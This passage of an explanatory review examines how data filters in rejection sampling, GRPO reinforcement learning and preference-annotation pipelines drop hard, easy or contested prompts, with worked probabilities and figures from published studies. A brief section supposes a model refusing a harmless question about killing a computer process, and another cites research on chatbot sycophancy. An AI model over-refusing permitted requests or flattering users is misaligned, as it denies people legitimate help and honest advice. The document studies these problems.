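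At an acceptance rate of $a$, getting 40 correct answers takes an expected $40/a$ tries, which is 80 when $a$ is 0.5 but 4,000 when it is 0.01. Tong and colleagues sampled about 150 million answers in total, using around 160 days of computing time on a single A100 graphics processor, to build datasets of about 590,000 examples each. They point out that the sampling only has to be done once and that a somewhat lower target might have worked nearly as well.

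They then trained four base models on each dataset and on an equally large one from plain rejection sampling. These are the average scores on six mathematics benchmarks:

| Base model | Plain rejection sampling | Uniform | Prop2Diff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 34.3 | 37.4 | 38.8 |
| Llama3-8B | 35.2 | 38.7 | 39.7 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 48.3 | 49.2 | 49.4 |
| Llama3-70B | 48.5 | 49.1 | 49.3 |

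The two weaker models gained about 4.5 points from Prop2Diff, and the two stronger ones gained about 1. Tong and colleagues gave no error bars, so the smaller gains could be noise. They suspect that the stronger models had already learned most of what they could from these questions, in which case adding new questions would help more than adding new answers to the existing ones.

Another fix, which took much less compute, added a single synthetic answer for each hard question that plain rejection sampling had missed. This barely improved scores on MATH. A retention rate would count all of those questions as recovered, so it is worth also tracking the number of answers per hard prompt. Unlike with hard questions, guaranteeing one answer to each easy question raised accuracy on grade-school problems by about 8 points when the dataset was small.

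### What later work changed

*Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a schedule that needs less sampling. The model tries every question twice, the unsolved ones 10 more times, and those still unsolved another 100 times. By the formulas above, a question with an acceptance rate of 0.5 would take 4.5 tries on average, and one with a rate of 0.05 would take 65 and have a 0.3% chance of being lost. The benefit to the trained model is less clear. Adding this data to the other training data raised accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 MATH problems, from 75.4% to 76.0%, but lowered it on the 2024 AIME competition from 16.7% to 13.3%. The paper does not compare the schedule with plain rejection sampling in the same setup, so these changes can't be attributed to the extra tries alone.

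*HS-STAR* (Xiong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) questions whether the hardest prompts deserve the most tries. It trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on the model's own answers. It used 100 samples per problem to estimate difficulty, then trained separate copies on easy problems (accuracy above 87.5%), hard ones (below 12.5%) and those in between. Compared with a copy trained on all the problems, the copy trained only on hard ones did much worse, and the copy trained on the middle group did slightly better.

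A shortage of data could partly explain this, because Xiong and colleagues' training method needs both a correct and an incorrect answer to each problem. With eight samples, a problem with an acceptance rate of 0.05 yields no correct answer 66% of the time. But the middle group still gave the best results when they spent the entire sampling budget on one group at a time. Tong and colleagues trained their models on answers from a separate model with specialized mathematical training, which may be why their very hard questions were more useful than those used when a model trains on its own answers.

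A better answer-writing model also raises the acceptance rate. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (Deng, Tong et al., 2026) sampled 16 answers per question from the newer Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, excluded questions with no correct answer, and trained baseline models on 100,000 of the resulting examples. The baseline averaged 50.2 on DeepSeekMath-7B, above the 49.4 that DART-Math reached with 590,000 examples, and came within about a point of DART-Math on Llama3-8B. The baseline used different questions as well as a different answer-writing model, so we can't tell which mattered more. Either way, very heavy sampling from an older model no longer looks like the obvious way to spend a budget.

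Some pipelines now drop easy prompts on purpose. *ScaleDiff* (2025) describes one that generates difficult mathematics problems, has a strong model solve them, and discards those that the model to be trained can already solve reliably. This filter and rules against rambling or unfinished solutions together removed about 43% of the samples. The developers did not check whether the generated problems were mathematically sound.

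Another option is to keep the failed answers. *OpenCodeReasoning* (Ahmad, Narenthiran et al., 2025) used DeepSeek's R1 to write solutions to programming problems, then trained the same 14-billion-parameter model on three versions of the results.

| Training data | Examples | LiveCodeBench | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|
| All solutions | 445,618 | 54.1 | 16.59 |
| Solutions that passed the tests | 151,251 | 47.0 | 15.34 |
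| Solutions that failed | 151,251 | 52.3 | 15.53 |

Training on the failed solutions worked better than training on the correct ones, by more than 5 points on LiveCodeBench. Ahmad and colleagues found that the failed solutions covered harder problems and suggest this as the reason. The experiment did not hold difficulty fixed, so we can't tell from it how much the errors hurt performance. But here, at least, losing the hard problems seems to have been worse than training on wrong answers to them. Failed programs probably also help because they may contain long stretches of sound reasoning, which a bad answer to a medical question may lack.

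Newer models still fail on many prompts. *Thinking with Reasoning Skills* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro both failed on 6,699 of 26,641 competitive-programming problems (25%). That project used the failures as lessons about what goes wrong, but a pipeline that kept only passing answers from these runs would have lost all 6,699 problems. More attempts or a stronger model would presumably solve some of them.

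### Requests for personal advice

Requests for personal advice have no answer key, so a pipeline needs a judge, often another language model. Published counts of the prompts that such judges eliminate are rare. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues, October 2026) gives a similar count, but for prompts dropped before the models were tested, not before they were trained. The paper is about sycophancy, which here means chatbots' tendency to take the user's side more often than people would.

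The researchers tested each model on four sets of 1,000 prompts. One set contains general requests for advice and another statements of harmful intent, including a confession of cheating on a girlfriend. Before scoring a reply, they had GPT-5-mini check whether it engaged with the user's situation. Refusals and rude or unhelpful replies passed. Replies failed if they corrected the user's grammar, continued the message as a story or repeated one phrase endlessly. The researchers discarded a prompt after five failed tries.

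They plot the number of discarded prompts without printing the figures, but their sample sizes and confidence intervals allow rough estimates. For Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, these are:

| How the model produced its replies | General advice prompts lost | Harmful-intent prompts lost |
|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | almost none | about 25 of 1,000 |
| Perspective-shift prompting | roughly 10 to 100 of 1,000 | roughly 270 to 300 of 1,000 |
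| After training against sycophancy | almost none | almost none |

In perspective-shift prompting, the model first rewrites the user's message in the third person and then replies to that version. This might make a confession look like fiction, which the model then continues or reviews. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe resampling as comparatively minimal on their other two sets, which consist of posts about personal conflicts. They found a similar pattern with the larger Qwen3-32B.

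Almost none or more than a quarter of the same 1,000 harmful-intent prompts were therefore lost, depending on how the model produced its replies. The subject of the prompts may also matter, since perspective-shift prompting lost far fewer general requests for advice than harmful-intent prompts. But the requests for advice are questions, while the harmful-intent prompts are statements, which give the model less to answer. The study can't separate the effect of subject from the effect of form.

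These losses could bias the comparison between methods, because the researchers scored each method only on its surviving prompts. For example, 17.3% of the surviving perspective-shift replies to harmful-intent prompts took a clear stance, compared with 85.5% after training against sycophancy. Even if every missing reply had taken a clear stance, the first figure would rise only to about 41%, which is still well below the second. Where the difference between methods is smaller, the missing replies might change the conclusion.

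### When the check is wrong

The acceptance rate depends on the checker as well as the model. Suppose the model answers a prompt correctly with probability $c$, the checker passes a correct answer with probability $s$, and it passes an incorrect one with probability $f$. Then

$$a = c\,s + (1-c)\,f$$

Suppose the model is right half the time, and the checker accepts only one correct answer in ten ($s = 0.1$) and never passes a wrong one. The acceptance rate is then 0.05. With four tries, the prompt is lost 81% of the time, the same as if the model were right only 5% of the time and the checker made no errors. If the reference answer is wrong, $s$ falls to zero, and extra tries can pass only when a wrong answer happens to match the reference.

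In *Cog-DRIFT*, Chen, Prasad and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B answer each of about 37,500 difficult mathematics problems 64 times. It produced no correct answer for 8,922 of them. GPT-5.4 judged only 5,922 of these to be complete and answerable. Some of the others were missing part of the question or referred to a figure that did not exist. GPT-5.4 also attempted each of the 8,922 problems three times, and its majority answer matched the reference for only 958.

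The remaining 7,964 are a mix of flawed questions, wrong reference answers and problems that GPT-5.4 got wrong, so we can't tell from them how many references were bad. Some of the 8,922 may also have failed by chance, since a problem with a 2% acceptance rate has a 27% chance of failing 64 times in a row. Still, a developer who treated the whole group as hard problems worth recovering would spend much of the budget on problems that no model could answer correctly.

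The model's wrong answers may help identify incorrect reference answers. Deng and colleagues found that harder problems usually produced a wider variety of wrong answers, but on some problems the model failed nearly every time and kept giving almost the same answer. They interpret this as a systematic misunderstanding by the model. An incorrect reference answer would produce the same pattern, so those problems seem like a good place for a person to start checking the references.

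Tong and colleagues replaced part of the official grading software for one olympiad benchmark because it failed to extract a noticeable share of the models' answers. A training pipeline that used such software could reject a correct answer because of its format.

Checks on code can also be unreliable, even though running a program looks like an objective test. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) describes a pipeline that generated additional tests for 257 programming problems. Before bad tests were filtered out, the additions lowered the pass rate of solutions recorded as correct on 134 of those problems. Some of the new tests were presumably wrong, although others may have exposed real bugs. The pipeline also removes a problem if more than 5% of its known-bad solutions pass the final tests, so prompts can also be lost because a checker is too lenient. *Thinking with Reasoning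 Skills* removed problems with unstable verdicts before running either of its two models. Judging by its totals, this step removed roughly 6,000 of about 34,000 problems, almost as many as the two models later failed to solve.

Personal advice often has no agreed answer to test the judge against. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues train their models with a simulated panel. A frozen copy of the model picks three people the advice could affect, such as a partner or a colleague. The model being trained writes ten candidate replies, and the copy simulates whether the user and each of those three people would veto each reply. Training favors replies that all four accept over replies that anyone vetoes. A prompt is therefore useless for training if all ten replies are vetoed or none are.

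Unanimous acceptance is hard to get for replies about a dispute. In the first round of training on advice questions, the panel vetoed about 85% of the replies that endorsed the user's actions and 84% of those that challenged them. If every reply had a 16% chance of unanimous acceptance, sampling ten replies per prompt would leave 17% of prompts without an acceptable reply. The share would be higher if some disputes were harder to settle than others, and the harder ones are likely to be the most contested.

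When the researchers applied the procedure to Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the simulated panel vetoed every reply, which left nothing to train on. They then had Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, adjust the settings for each new model. They suggested removing the simulated user from the panel if it vetoed almost every reply that pushed back, since the method is meant to keep those replies. They also warned about simulated people who invent complaints or who treat helping someone cope with a problem as endorsing it. With the adjusted settings, the method also reduced sycophancy in Llama, using the same kinds of prompt that had previously produced no training data.

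## Prompts left out of reinforcement learning

Like the simulated panel of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, several popular reinforcement learning methods use only the differences between answers to the same prompt, so a prompt can be too easy or too hard to be useful.

### Why equal rewards teach the model nothing

DeepSeek introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) to train a mathematics model, and many developers now use it or a variant. At each training step, it handles a prompt as follows:

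1. The model writes a group of $G$ answers, often 8 or 16.
2. A checker gives each answer a reward $R_i$, such as 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward $\mu$ from each reward and divides by the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the group's rewards to get the answer's *advantage*:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

4. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

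If one of eight answers is correct, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the correct answer gets an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong one gets −0.38. If four are correct, the advantages are 1 and −1. If all eight are correct, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. Implementations then set the advantage to zero (*SCOPE-RL*, 2026), so the reward provides no gradient for updating the model. Researchers call prompts with identical rewards zero-variance prompts. Some versions of GRPO also penalize the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself, and that penalty still applies to these prompts.

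Let $p$ be the prompt's acceptance rate. The chance that all $G$ answers pass is $p^G$, and the chance that all fail is $(1-p)^G$, so

$$P(\text{zero variance}) = p^G + (1-p)^G$$

| Acceptance rate | Zero variance with 8 answers | With 16 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8% | under 0.01% |
| 0.2 or 0.8 | 17% | 3% |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 66% | 44% |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 92% | 85% |

Rejection sampling almost never loses a prompt with an acceptance rate of 0.95, but GRPO gets nothing from it two-thirds of the time.

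### Skipping a prompt and deleting it

If 200 of the 512 prompts in a batch have zero variance, the model learns from only 312, and the update is noisier. DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, addresses this with *dynamic sampling*. The developer draws more prompts than the batch needs, has the model answer them, discards any prompt whose answers all earned the same reward, and repeats until the batch is full.

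This takes a lot of compute because the model has to finish its answers before the developer can discard them. The method in *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) first predicts each prompt's success rate, then samples answers only for prompts with a predicted rate in the middle of the range. If the prediction is wrong, the developer never sees the answers that would have revealed the mistake. Other methods aim for prompts with an acceptance rate near 0.5, where a pass-or-fail reward varies most, according to *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026).

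Dynamic sampling skips a prompt for one step. The prompt can return on the next pass through the data, when the model may have improved, so it joins the drop set only if every visit fails. If each visit samples eight answers and the acceptance rate stays at 0.05, the chance that seven visits all fail is about 6%. If the developer instead tested the pool once and deleted every zero-variance prompt, the chance of deleting this prompt would be 66%.

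Some developers delete prompts. Qu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LiteResearcher*, trained a small model to research questions on the web. Before each stage of reinforcement learning, they had the model try each question eight times and kept only the questions it answered correctly one to seven times. They considered the questions it never answered correctly to be impossible or too noisy.

*ReNCE* (Zhang and Stratos, 2026) uses both approaches. It temporarily skips a prompt if more than half of its answers succeed, and permanently deletes it if more than 80% do. With eight answers, deletion requires seven or eight successes. A prompt that the model gets wrong 30% of the time has a 26% chance of being deleted on a single visit and a 77% chance of being deleted within five.

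Their pseudocode also measures success as the share of answers tied for the highest reward in the group. Taken literally, this rule would delete a prompt as "mastered" if all eight answers failed with the same low reward. The surrounding text suggests they did not intend this, and their code may handle it differently. It is worth checking the code before reusing the method, because the error would remove the hardest prompts.

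### Always solved and never solved

By the end of training, most zero-variance prompts may be ones that the model always solves. In *Composition-RL*, Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 12,000 MATH problems. The share of problems that the model always solved rose from near zero to more than half within 50 steps, then leveled off at around 75%. The share it never solved was only about 5% at step 250. That leaves about 2,400 problems the model could still learn from.

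The always-solved share also depends on model size. In *Explore Data Left Behind in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) measured it after training three models with DAPO. They also varied the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are.

| Model | Temperature 1.0 | Temperature 1.1 | Temperature 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.7% | 6.2% | 2.8% |
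| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.3% | 15.5% | 5.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 74.8% | 62.1% | 34.8% |

These losses partly reflect the models' improvement, because the share of prompts they always solved was 0% for all three models before training. However, when the temperature rose to 1.2, the 32B model failed at least once on more than half of the prompts it had always solved at the lower temperature.

When the prompt pool is harder for the model, filtering discards difficult prompts more often than easy ones. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) tracked 901 prompts through five GRPO runs, with each prompt appearing about seven times per run. Zero-variance filtering discarded 68.2% of appearances for prompts labeled "unlearnable", 53.2% for "learnable" prompts and 21.3% for easy ones. Even the unlearnable prompts therefore contributed to the update about a third of the time. When they did, GRPO scaled their rewards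 up by about 17% more than those of easy prompts, because dividing by the standard deviation magnifies a rare success. This offsets only a small part of the effect of filtering. The paper is about how reliable such difficulty labels are, so the categories are uncertain.

A filter based on reward differences can also change the mix of subjects. The *OmniFysics-Nano-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a small model for text, images and video. Its developers sampled four answers to each prompt and deleted the prompts whose answers all received the same reward. This removed 74% of mathematics prompts, 70% of video prompts and 44% of prompts about images. In a pool split equally between mathematics and image prompts, these rates would reduce the share of mathematics from 50% to 32%. The rates don't separate prompts that were too easy from those that were too hard. Four answers is also a small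 sample, so the filter probably deleted some prompts that the model can occasionally solve.

### Is anything lost when the gradient is zero?

A developer could argue that these filters have no downside. A zero-variance prompt provides no gradient from the reward even if it stays in the batch, so removing it only saves time.

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tested this directly. The researchers had Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B try MATH problems 512 times each and picked out 190 that it always or never solved. When they trained the model on these, the advantages vanished and the penalty for drifting from the reference model dominated the updates, as the formula predicts.

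But most zero-variance prompts in an ordinary run have not passed or failed 512 times in a row. A zero gradient describes one group of eight answers, and the next group from the same prompt may be mixed. The same study gives better evidence on this, because the researchers also sorted the training problems by how the untrained model did in eight tries and trained separate copies on each group. These are average scores on five mathematics benchmarks:

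| Training problems | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.9 | 36.1 |
| All | 37.6 | 46.7 |
| All eight answers correct | 33.6 | 43.0 |
| Some correct, some wrong | 38.1 | 47.6 |
| All eight answers wrong | 31.9 | 35.5 |

Training on only the mixed problems worked slightly better than training on all the problems. But the difference is less than a point, and one more correct answer on the 30-question AIME competition would raise the average by 0.67, so it is safer to conclude that removing the easiest and hardest problems did no harm here. Training on only the always-correct problems also raised the scores, by 2.7 and 6.9 points, presumably because the model still got some of them wrong during training.

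Training on the hardest problems had unpredictable effects. On one geometry problem, the model sometimes wrote "40" without any reasoning, which happened to be correct. When the researchers trained it on that problem alone, its average answer shrank from 511 tokens to 46, and its accuracy on MATH500 fell from 65.0% to 48.4%. GRPO magnifies the effect of such flukes by giving a lone success a large advantage. Yet training on another problem that the model had initially failed raised its MATH500 accuracy from 64.0% to 70.2%. A filter based only on pass rates would treat both problems the same way.

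It is also unclear how much dynamic sampling helps. In *Cost-Aware Learning* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 71.2 with plain GRPO and 70.6 when the researchers replaced zero-variance prompts with others.

### Putting these prompts back to use

Liu and colleagues used the finding that a higher temperature brings back mistakes. Their method, ERPO, raises a prompt's temperature a little each time the model solves it in every attempt, up to a limit. Once the model makes some mistakes, the prompt's group again contains both right and wrong answers. Average scores on four mathematics benchmarks rose from 30.7 to 31.9 for the 3B model and from 41.8 to 42.8 for the 7B model.

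They also tried adding one imaginary wrong answer to each all-correct group. In a group of 16 correct answers, each correct answer then gets an advantage of 0.25, so the update reinforces what the model already does. This raised the 3B model's average to 32.1 but did not help the 7B model, which scored 41.7.

Xu and colleagues make problems harder by joining them, using the answer to one problem as a quantity in the next, so the model has to solve both. If it solves each problem 90% of the time, independently, it solves the pair 81% of the time, and the chance that all eight attempts are correct falls from 43% to 19%. For Qwen3-4B-Base, a set of joined problems as large as the original dataset raised the average score on six benchmarks from 28.1 to 30.3.

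Their 30B model improved much more, from 29.2 to 40.7. Part of this gain may come from a weak baseline, since ordinary training left the 30B model well below a 14B model (37.5). The joined problems also came from the whole pool, not only from always-solved prompts, so recovering those prompts may explain only some of the gain.

*Prompt replay* (2026) describes reusing prompts that recently produced informative groups. This greatly reduced the number of zero-variance prompts and sped up learning, but accuracy eventually leveled off at the same point as the baseline.

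In *Learning from Hard Prompts*, Gan, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that dynamic sampling weakens learning from hard prompts. They prove that with eight answers per prompt and an acceptance rate of 0.1, dynamic sampling multiplies the average size of a wrong answer's advantage by 1.92 but barely changes that of a correct one. The average for wrong answers rises because dynamic sampling removes the all-wrong groups, whose answers had an advantage of zero. It does not change the advantages within the remaining groups, where the positive and negative advantages still cancel out, so the theorem seems a weak reason to expect a distortion.

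Their remedy is more convincing. They doubled the advantage of correct answers to prompts that the model solved less than half the time. This raised average accuracy by about 5 points over the best alternative for both a 4B and an 8B model. They reported the best checkpoint for each method, so all the scores may be somewhat inflated.

### Questions without a checkable answer

All of these methods need a way to score answers, so developers often remove questions they have no way to score. In *BIG-MATH*, Albalak, Phung and colleagues (2025) started with about 643,000 mathematics problems and kept those with a single answer that a program could check. Their filters flagged 87,984 questions with several parts, 40,509 requests for proofs, and 117,018 multiple-choice questions, whose answers a model can guess. Some problems fell into more than one category.

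The proof filter flagged 30,357 problems from an olympiad collection of about 150,000, but only 5 from a similarly large set of grade-school word problems. Another rule removed problems from several sources if their solutions did not contain exactly one boxed answer, which probably eliminated more proofs. Albalak and colleagues considered translating proofs into a formal language that a computer can check, but worried that the translation would introduce errors. Models have since become much better at formal proofs, so that worry is now a weaker reason to leave proofs out.

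Albalak and colleagues recovered some of the multiple-choice questions by having a model rewrite them without the options. After checking the rewrites, they had 88,983 questions. They then removed any that their test models never solved or that the smaller model always solved, which eliminated 45%. After the remaining filters, they had 47,010. They acknowledge that they used a similar rule to remove original problems the models never solved, and that it very likely removed some that were merely too difficult for the models.

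LiteResearcher filters out open-ended questions on any subject. The answer must be something like a number, name, date or place, and the question should not use words such as "how" or "why". One rejected question is how a teacher in Valencia in 1937 used the natural environment in lessons. The answer is that pupils visited vegetable gardens and orange trees, watched the plants grow and drew them. The filter accepts questions about the guns on a Swedish fighter plane and a tennis player's record in finals. A question about which fruit trees the pupils visited might also pass, but it would test much less understanding of history.

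Few explanatory questions reach this filter, because Qu and colleagues told the model that wrote the questions to look for facts and avoid opinions and general statements. In survey terms, this is mainly a coverage error, since the pool had few such questions before filtering.

Keeping broader questions does not help much if the checker cannot recognize a good answer. *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) used human judgments of answers to 50 mathematics prompts and 50 general ones to measure how well a rule-based checker separated correct answers from incorrect ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the checker scored 0.95 on mathematics but only 0.61 on general questions, mainly because it missed correct answers in unfamiliar wording. A difficulty filter that relied on this checker could delete prompts the model had answered well.

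Yu and colleagues replaced the checker with a reward based on the probability that the model assigns to a reference answer after its reasoning. An earlier method used a similar reward but left out prompts whose reference answers were longer than seven tokens. Yu and colleagues removed that limit by averaging the token probabilities. Their method still needs a reference answer, which a question about abortion law may not have.

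### Rewards for safety and values

Researchers have measured zero-variance prompts mainly in mathematics, and nobody seems to have published similar figures for safety training, but the formula applies to any pass-or-fail reward. Suppose a model refuses 99% of the time when asked a harmless question about killing a computer process, because the question resembles one about violence. If the reward favors helpful answers, 92% of groups of eight responses will contain only refusals, all with the same low score. Those groups give the model no training signal to stop refusing, and a filter that requires at least one success would probably delete the question.

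Always-solved prompts could matter more for safety than for mathematics. If a model gives dangerous advice about overdoses once in 1,000 answers, more than 99% of groups of eight answers will contain no dangerous advice. Arithmetic mistakes at that rate rarely matter, but a model with millions of users could give the dangerous advice many times. Raising the temperature might help developers find such failures. Joining problems together would probably not work, because Xu and colleagues' method needs a numerical answer to pass from one question to the next.

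Many safety rewards are graded scores, which are rarely identical. GRPO divides by their standard deviation, which exaggerates small differences. If half the answers score 0.701 and the rest score 0.699, their advantages are 1 and −1, the same as if half had scored 1 and half 0. This gives developers a reason to remove prompts whose scores are nearly equal. Yu and colleagues do this with a threshold that follows the average spread of rewards during training. Removing the filter lowered their model's score from 55.4 to 52.5 on TheoremQA, a science benchmark, and from 56.5 to 55.1 on Minerva, a mathematics benchmark.

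Such a filter depends on the reward model scoring good and bad answers differently. If it gives good and bad answers about abortion law similar scores, the filter will remove the subject. Scores can also vary for irrelevant reasons. *Stockmark-Nemotron-3-Nano-Omni-JapanDocReader* (2026), which describes a document-reading model, checked whether scores varied because of reading skill or only because some outputs had invalid formatting. For safety scores, the equivalent check might be whether they vary only with an answer's length or tone.

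Another option is to compare answers with each other. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained a model for creative writing by having a judge model compare each answer with one picked at random from the same group. Even if all eight answers in a group are poor, some can still win their comparisons, so fewer hard prompts should be lost, although the model may learn to imitate the least bad answer.

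Filtering can also narrow the data used to train the judge. Jia and colleagues started with 30,000 pairs of writing samples and kept about 10,000 in which another reward model gave the preferred sample a high score and a clear lead. If a developer trained a judge of values this way, the training data would include few of the close calls on which people are most likely to disagree.

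## Contested prompts removed when people disagree

Developers usually collect several votes on each preference comparison and combine them into one label, but many drop the comparison if the votes conflict. HelpSteer2, a widely used dataset from Nvidia, has only one pair of answers per prompt, so dropping the comparison also removes the prompt. Prompts about abortion or assisted dying seem especially likely to be lost this way, but prompts can also be lost because annotators disagree about how long an answer should be.

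### From several votes to one label

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, describe the rules that Nvidia used for a later version of the dataset. Three to five annotators scored each pair of answers from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). They could not choose 0, because the researchers wanted to discourage fence-sitting, but they could say that neither answer was valid. The researchers then processed the scores in four steps:

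1. Find the three scores that are closest together and ignore the rest.
2. Remove the comparison if those three scores span more than 2 points.
3. Average the three scores and round to the nearest whole number.
4. Leave the comparison out of training if the result is 0.

The first two rows below are the researchers' own examples.

| Scores | Three closest | Result |
|---|---|---|
| −3, −1, 2, 3 | −1, 2, 3 | Removed (span of 4) |
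| −1, −1, 1 | −1, −1, 1 | Removed (average rounds to 0) |
| 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | Kept, second answer better |
| −3, −3, 2, 2, 2 | 2, 2, 2 | Kept, second answer better |

Annotators cannot score 0, so when three of them disagree about the winner, their scores can be within 2 points of each other only if they are a mix of −1 and 1. The average of any such mix rounds to 0. The rules therefore remove every comparison in which the three annotators with the closest scores disagree about the winner, and no others.

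In the last row, the comparison is kept even though two annotators thought the first answer was much better, and the final label doesn't reflect their scores. Whether a comparison is kept also depends on how many people vote. Suppose annotators are evenly split and always score −2 or 2. The comparison is kept 25% of the time with three annotators, 63% of the time with four, and always with five, because at least three of the five must agree. Adding annotators doesn't make the prompt less contested, and the label is close to random.

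The original *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) had three people rate each answer's helpfulness on a five-point scale, and recruited two more if the ratings were more than 2 points apart. In a slide presentation about the dataset, Wang and colleagues give the example of ratings of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 4, which they reduce to three zeros. The discarded 4 could be a mistake, or it could come from the only annotator who knew the subject.

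Comparisons can also be lost when annotators vote that neither answer is valid. *HelpSteer2-Preference* ignored those votes and used the others. Its successor, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), removed a comparison if even one annotator voted this way. If each annotator independently has a 10% chance of doing so, the rule removes 27% of comparisons with three annotators and 41% with five. It probably removes more hard prompts than contested ones, because it applies when both answers are very bad.

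### How much the published datasets lose

| Dataset | Reason for removal | Share removed |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | Helpfulness ratings more than 2 points apart | About 10% of samples |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Scores more than 2 points apart | 10% of comparisons |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Average score of 0 | 22% of the remainder |
| Omni-RewardBench | Conflicting preferences | 15% |

The two HelpSteer2-Preference rules together removed about 30% of comparisons, leaving 7,118. The 10% figure for HelpSteer2 covers only the last step. Nvidia and the company that supplied the annotators excluded about half of all individual ratings at various stages, including those from people who consistently disagreed with others. Excluding those people could remove careless annotators, but it could also remove every rating from someone with sincere minority views.

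HelpSteer2-Preference measures agreement with a weighted Cohen's kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. Kappa rose from 0.489 before filtering to 0.878 afterwards. The increase is weak evidence that the remaining labels are more accurate, since removing disagreement raises measured agreement almost by definition.

HelpSteer3-Preference uses the same 2-point limit. Wang and colleagues interpret wider disagreement as a sign that a task was "overly subjective" or that annotators had missed something important. They also excluded comparisons with an average score of 0 from reward-model training, though they kept them in the public release. This exclusion probably affects some languages more than others, because scores for English prompts about general topics clustered around −2 and 2, while scores for multilingual prompts clustered around 0. Wang and colleagues suggest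 that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, or that their annotators, who came from a separate company, may have hedged more. In the second case, Korean and French prompts would drop out because of how one company's annotators score.

In *Omni-Reward*, Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) built Omni-RewardBench, a test set for evaluating reward models for text, images, video and audio. Three computer science PhD students annotated the examples. The team first discarded 23% of the examples because the judging criteria were invalid, then 15% because the annotators' preferences conflicted. Removing the disputed examples doesn't directly harm the trained model, but it means the test can't measure how a reward model handles those disputes.

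Applying similar rules to AI judges can remove far more data. Yao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Less Data, Better Alignment*, had a small model write four answers to each of 13,559 prompts. Three copies of another model scored the answers, one for helpfulness, one for factuality and one for conciseness. The researchers kept an answer only if its three scores were close together and either all high or all low. This left 1,871 of 54,236 answers (3.45%). Even if each came from a different prompt, 86% of the prompts dropped out.

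The trained model's average score on a general benchmark rose slightly, from 7.41 to 7.50 out of 10, but its mathematics score fell from 6.45 to 5.70. Yao and colleagues suspect that the conciseness judge penalized long derivations and that filtering made the already rare mathematics prompts rarer. The filter may not be the only cause, since training with a standard method on 10,000 ordinary comparisons lowered the mathematics score more.

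### What annotators disagree about

Whether these losses matter depends on what the annotators disagreed about. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) obtained the individual votes behind two datasets for *Diverging Preferences*. MultiPref has about 10,000 comparisons, each judged by four annotators who could declare a tie or say whether their preference was slight or significant. HelpSteer2 had about 12,000 comparisons before the removals. The researchers inferred preferences from its ratings, treating a difference of 1 point as slight and 2 or more as significant.

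"Diverging Preferences: When Do Annotators Disagree and Do Models Know?" counts preferences as diverging if annotators disagreed about which answer was better and at least one of them had a significant preference. Preferences diverged in 39% of MultiPref comparisons and 24% of HelpSteer2 comparisons. Annotators had significant preferences on both sides in 11% of MultiPref comparisons and 15% of HelpSteer2 comparisons. Since HelpSteer2's final filter removed only about 10% of samples, more than half of its diverging comparisons must have stayed in the dataset, each with a single score that didn't show the disagreement.

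Zhang and colleagues then read samples of the diverging comparisons to identify the causes. A comparison could have more than one cause, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 356 words or 53 on whether to give a gold or silver necklace | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Lists or headings in a comparison of hot pots | 20% | 32% |
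| Taste | A bean recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Technical depth | An explanation of Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Vague request | "Pretend you are a postgresql server" | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | A wrong method for a number theory problem | 14% | 24% |
| Limits of the model's ability | A sum written in scrambled text | 4% | 4% |
| Safety | Acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet | 16% | 0% |
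| Whether to refuse | A video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| How to refuse | A loaded question about Latinos | 20% | 0% |

The categories in the last three rows come closest to disputes over values. They account for up to 41% of the diverging comparisons in MultiPref but about 4% in HelpSteer2. Differences in the prompts probably explain much of this gap. MultiPref includes prompts from a collection that Anthropic built to study harmful behavior. HelpSteer2 relies mostly on chats that users chose to share, and its annotators had instructions to flag unsafe content. A rule that removes prompts when annotators disagree can affect only the sensitive prompts that earlier filters let through.

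HelpSteer2's rules therefore probably removed many more disputes over style than over values. The estimate is rough, because the researchers sorted at most 150 comparisons per dataset and agreed only moderately on the causes. They also sampled from all the diverging comparisons, and the ones Nvidia removed may have had a different mix of causes.

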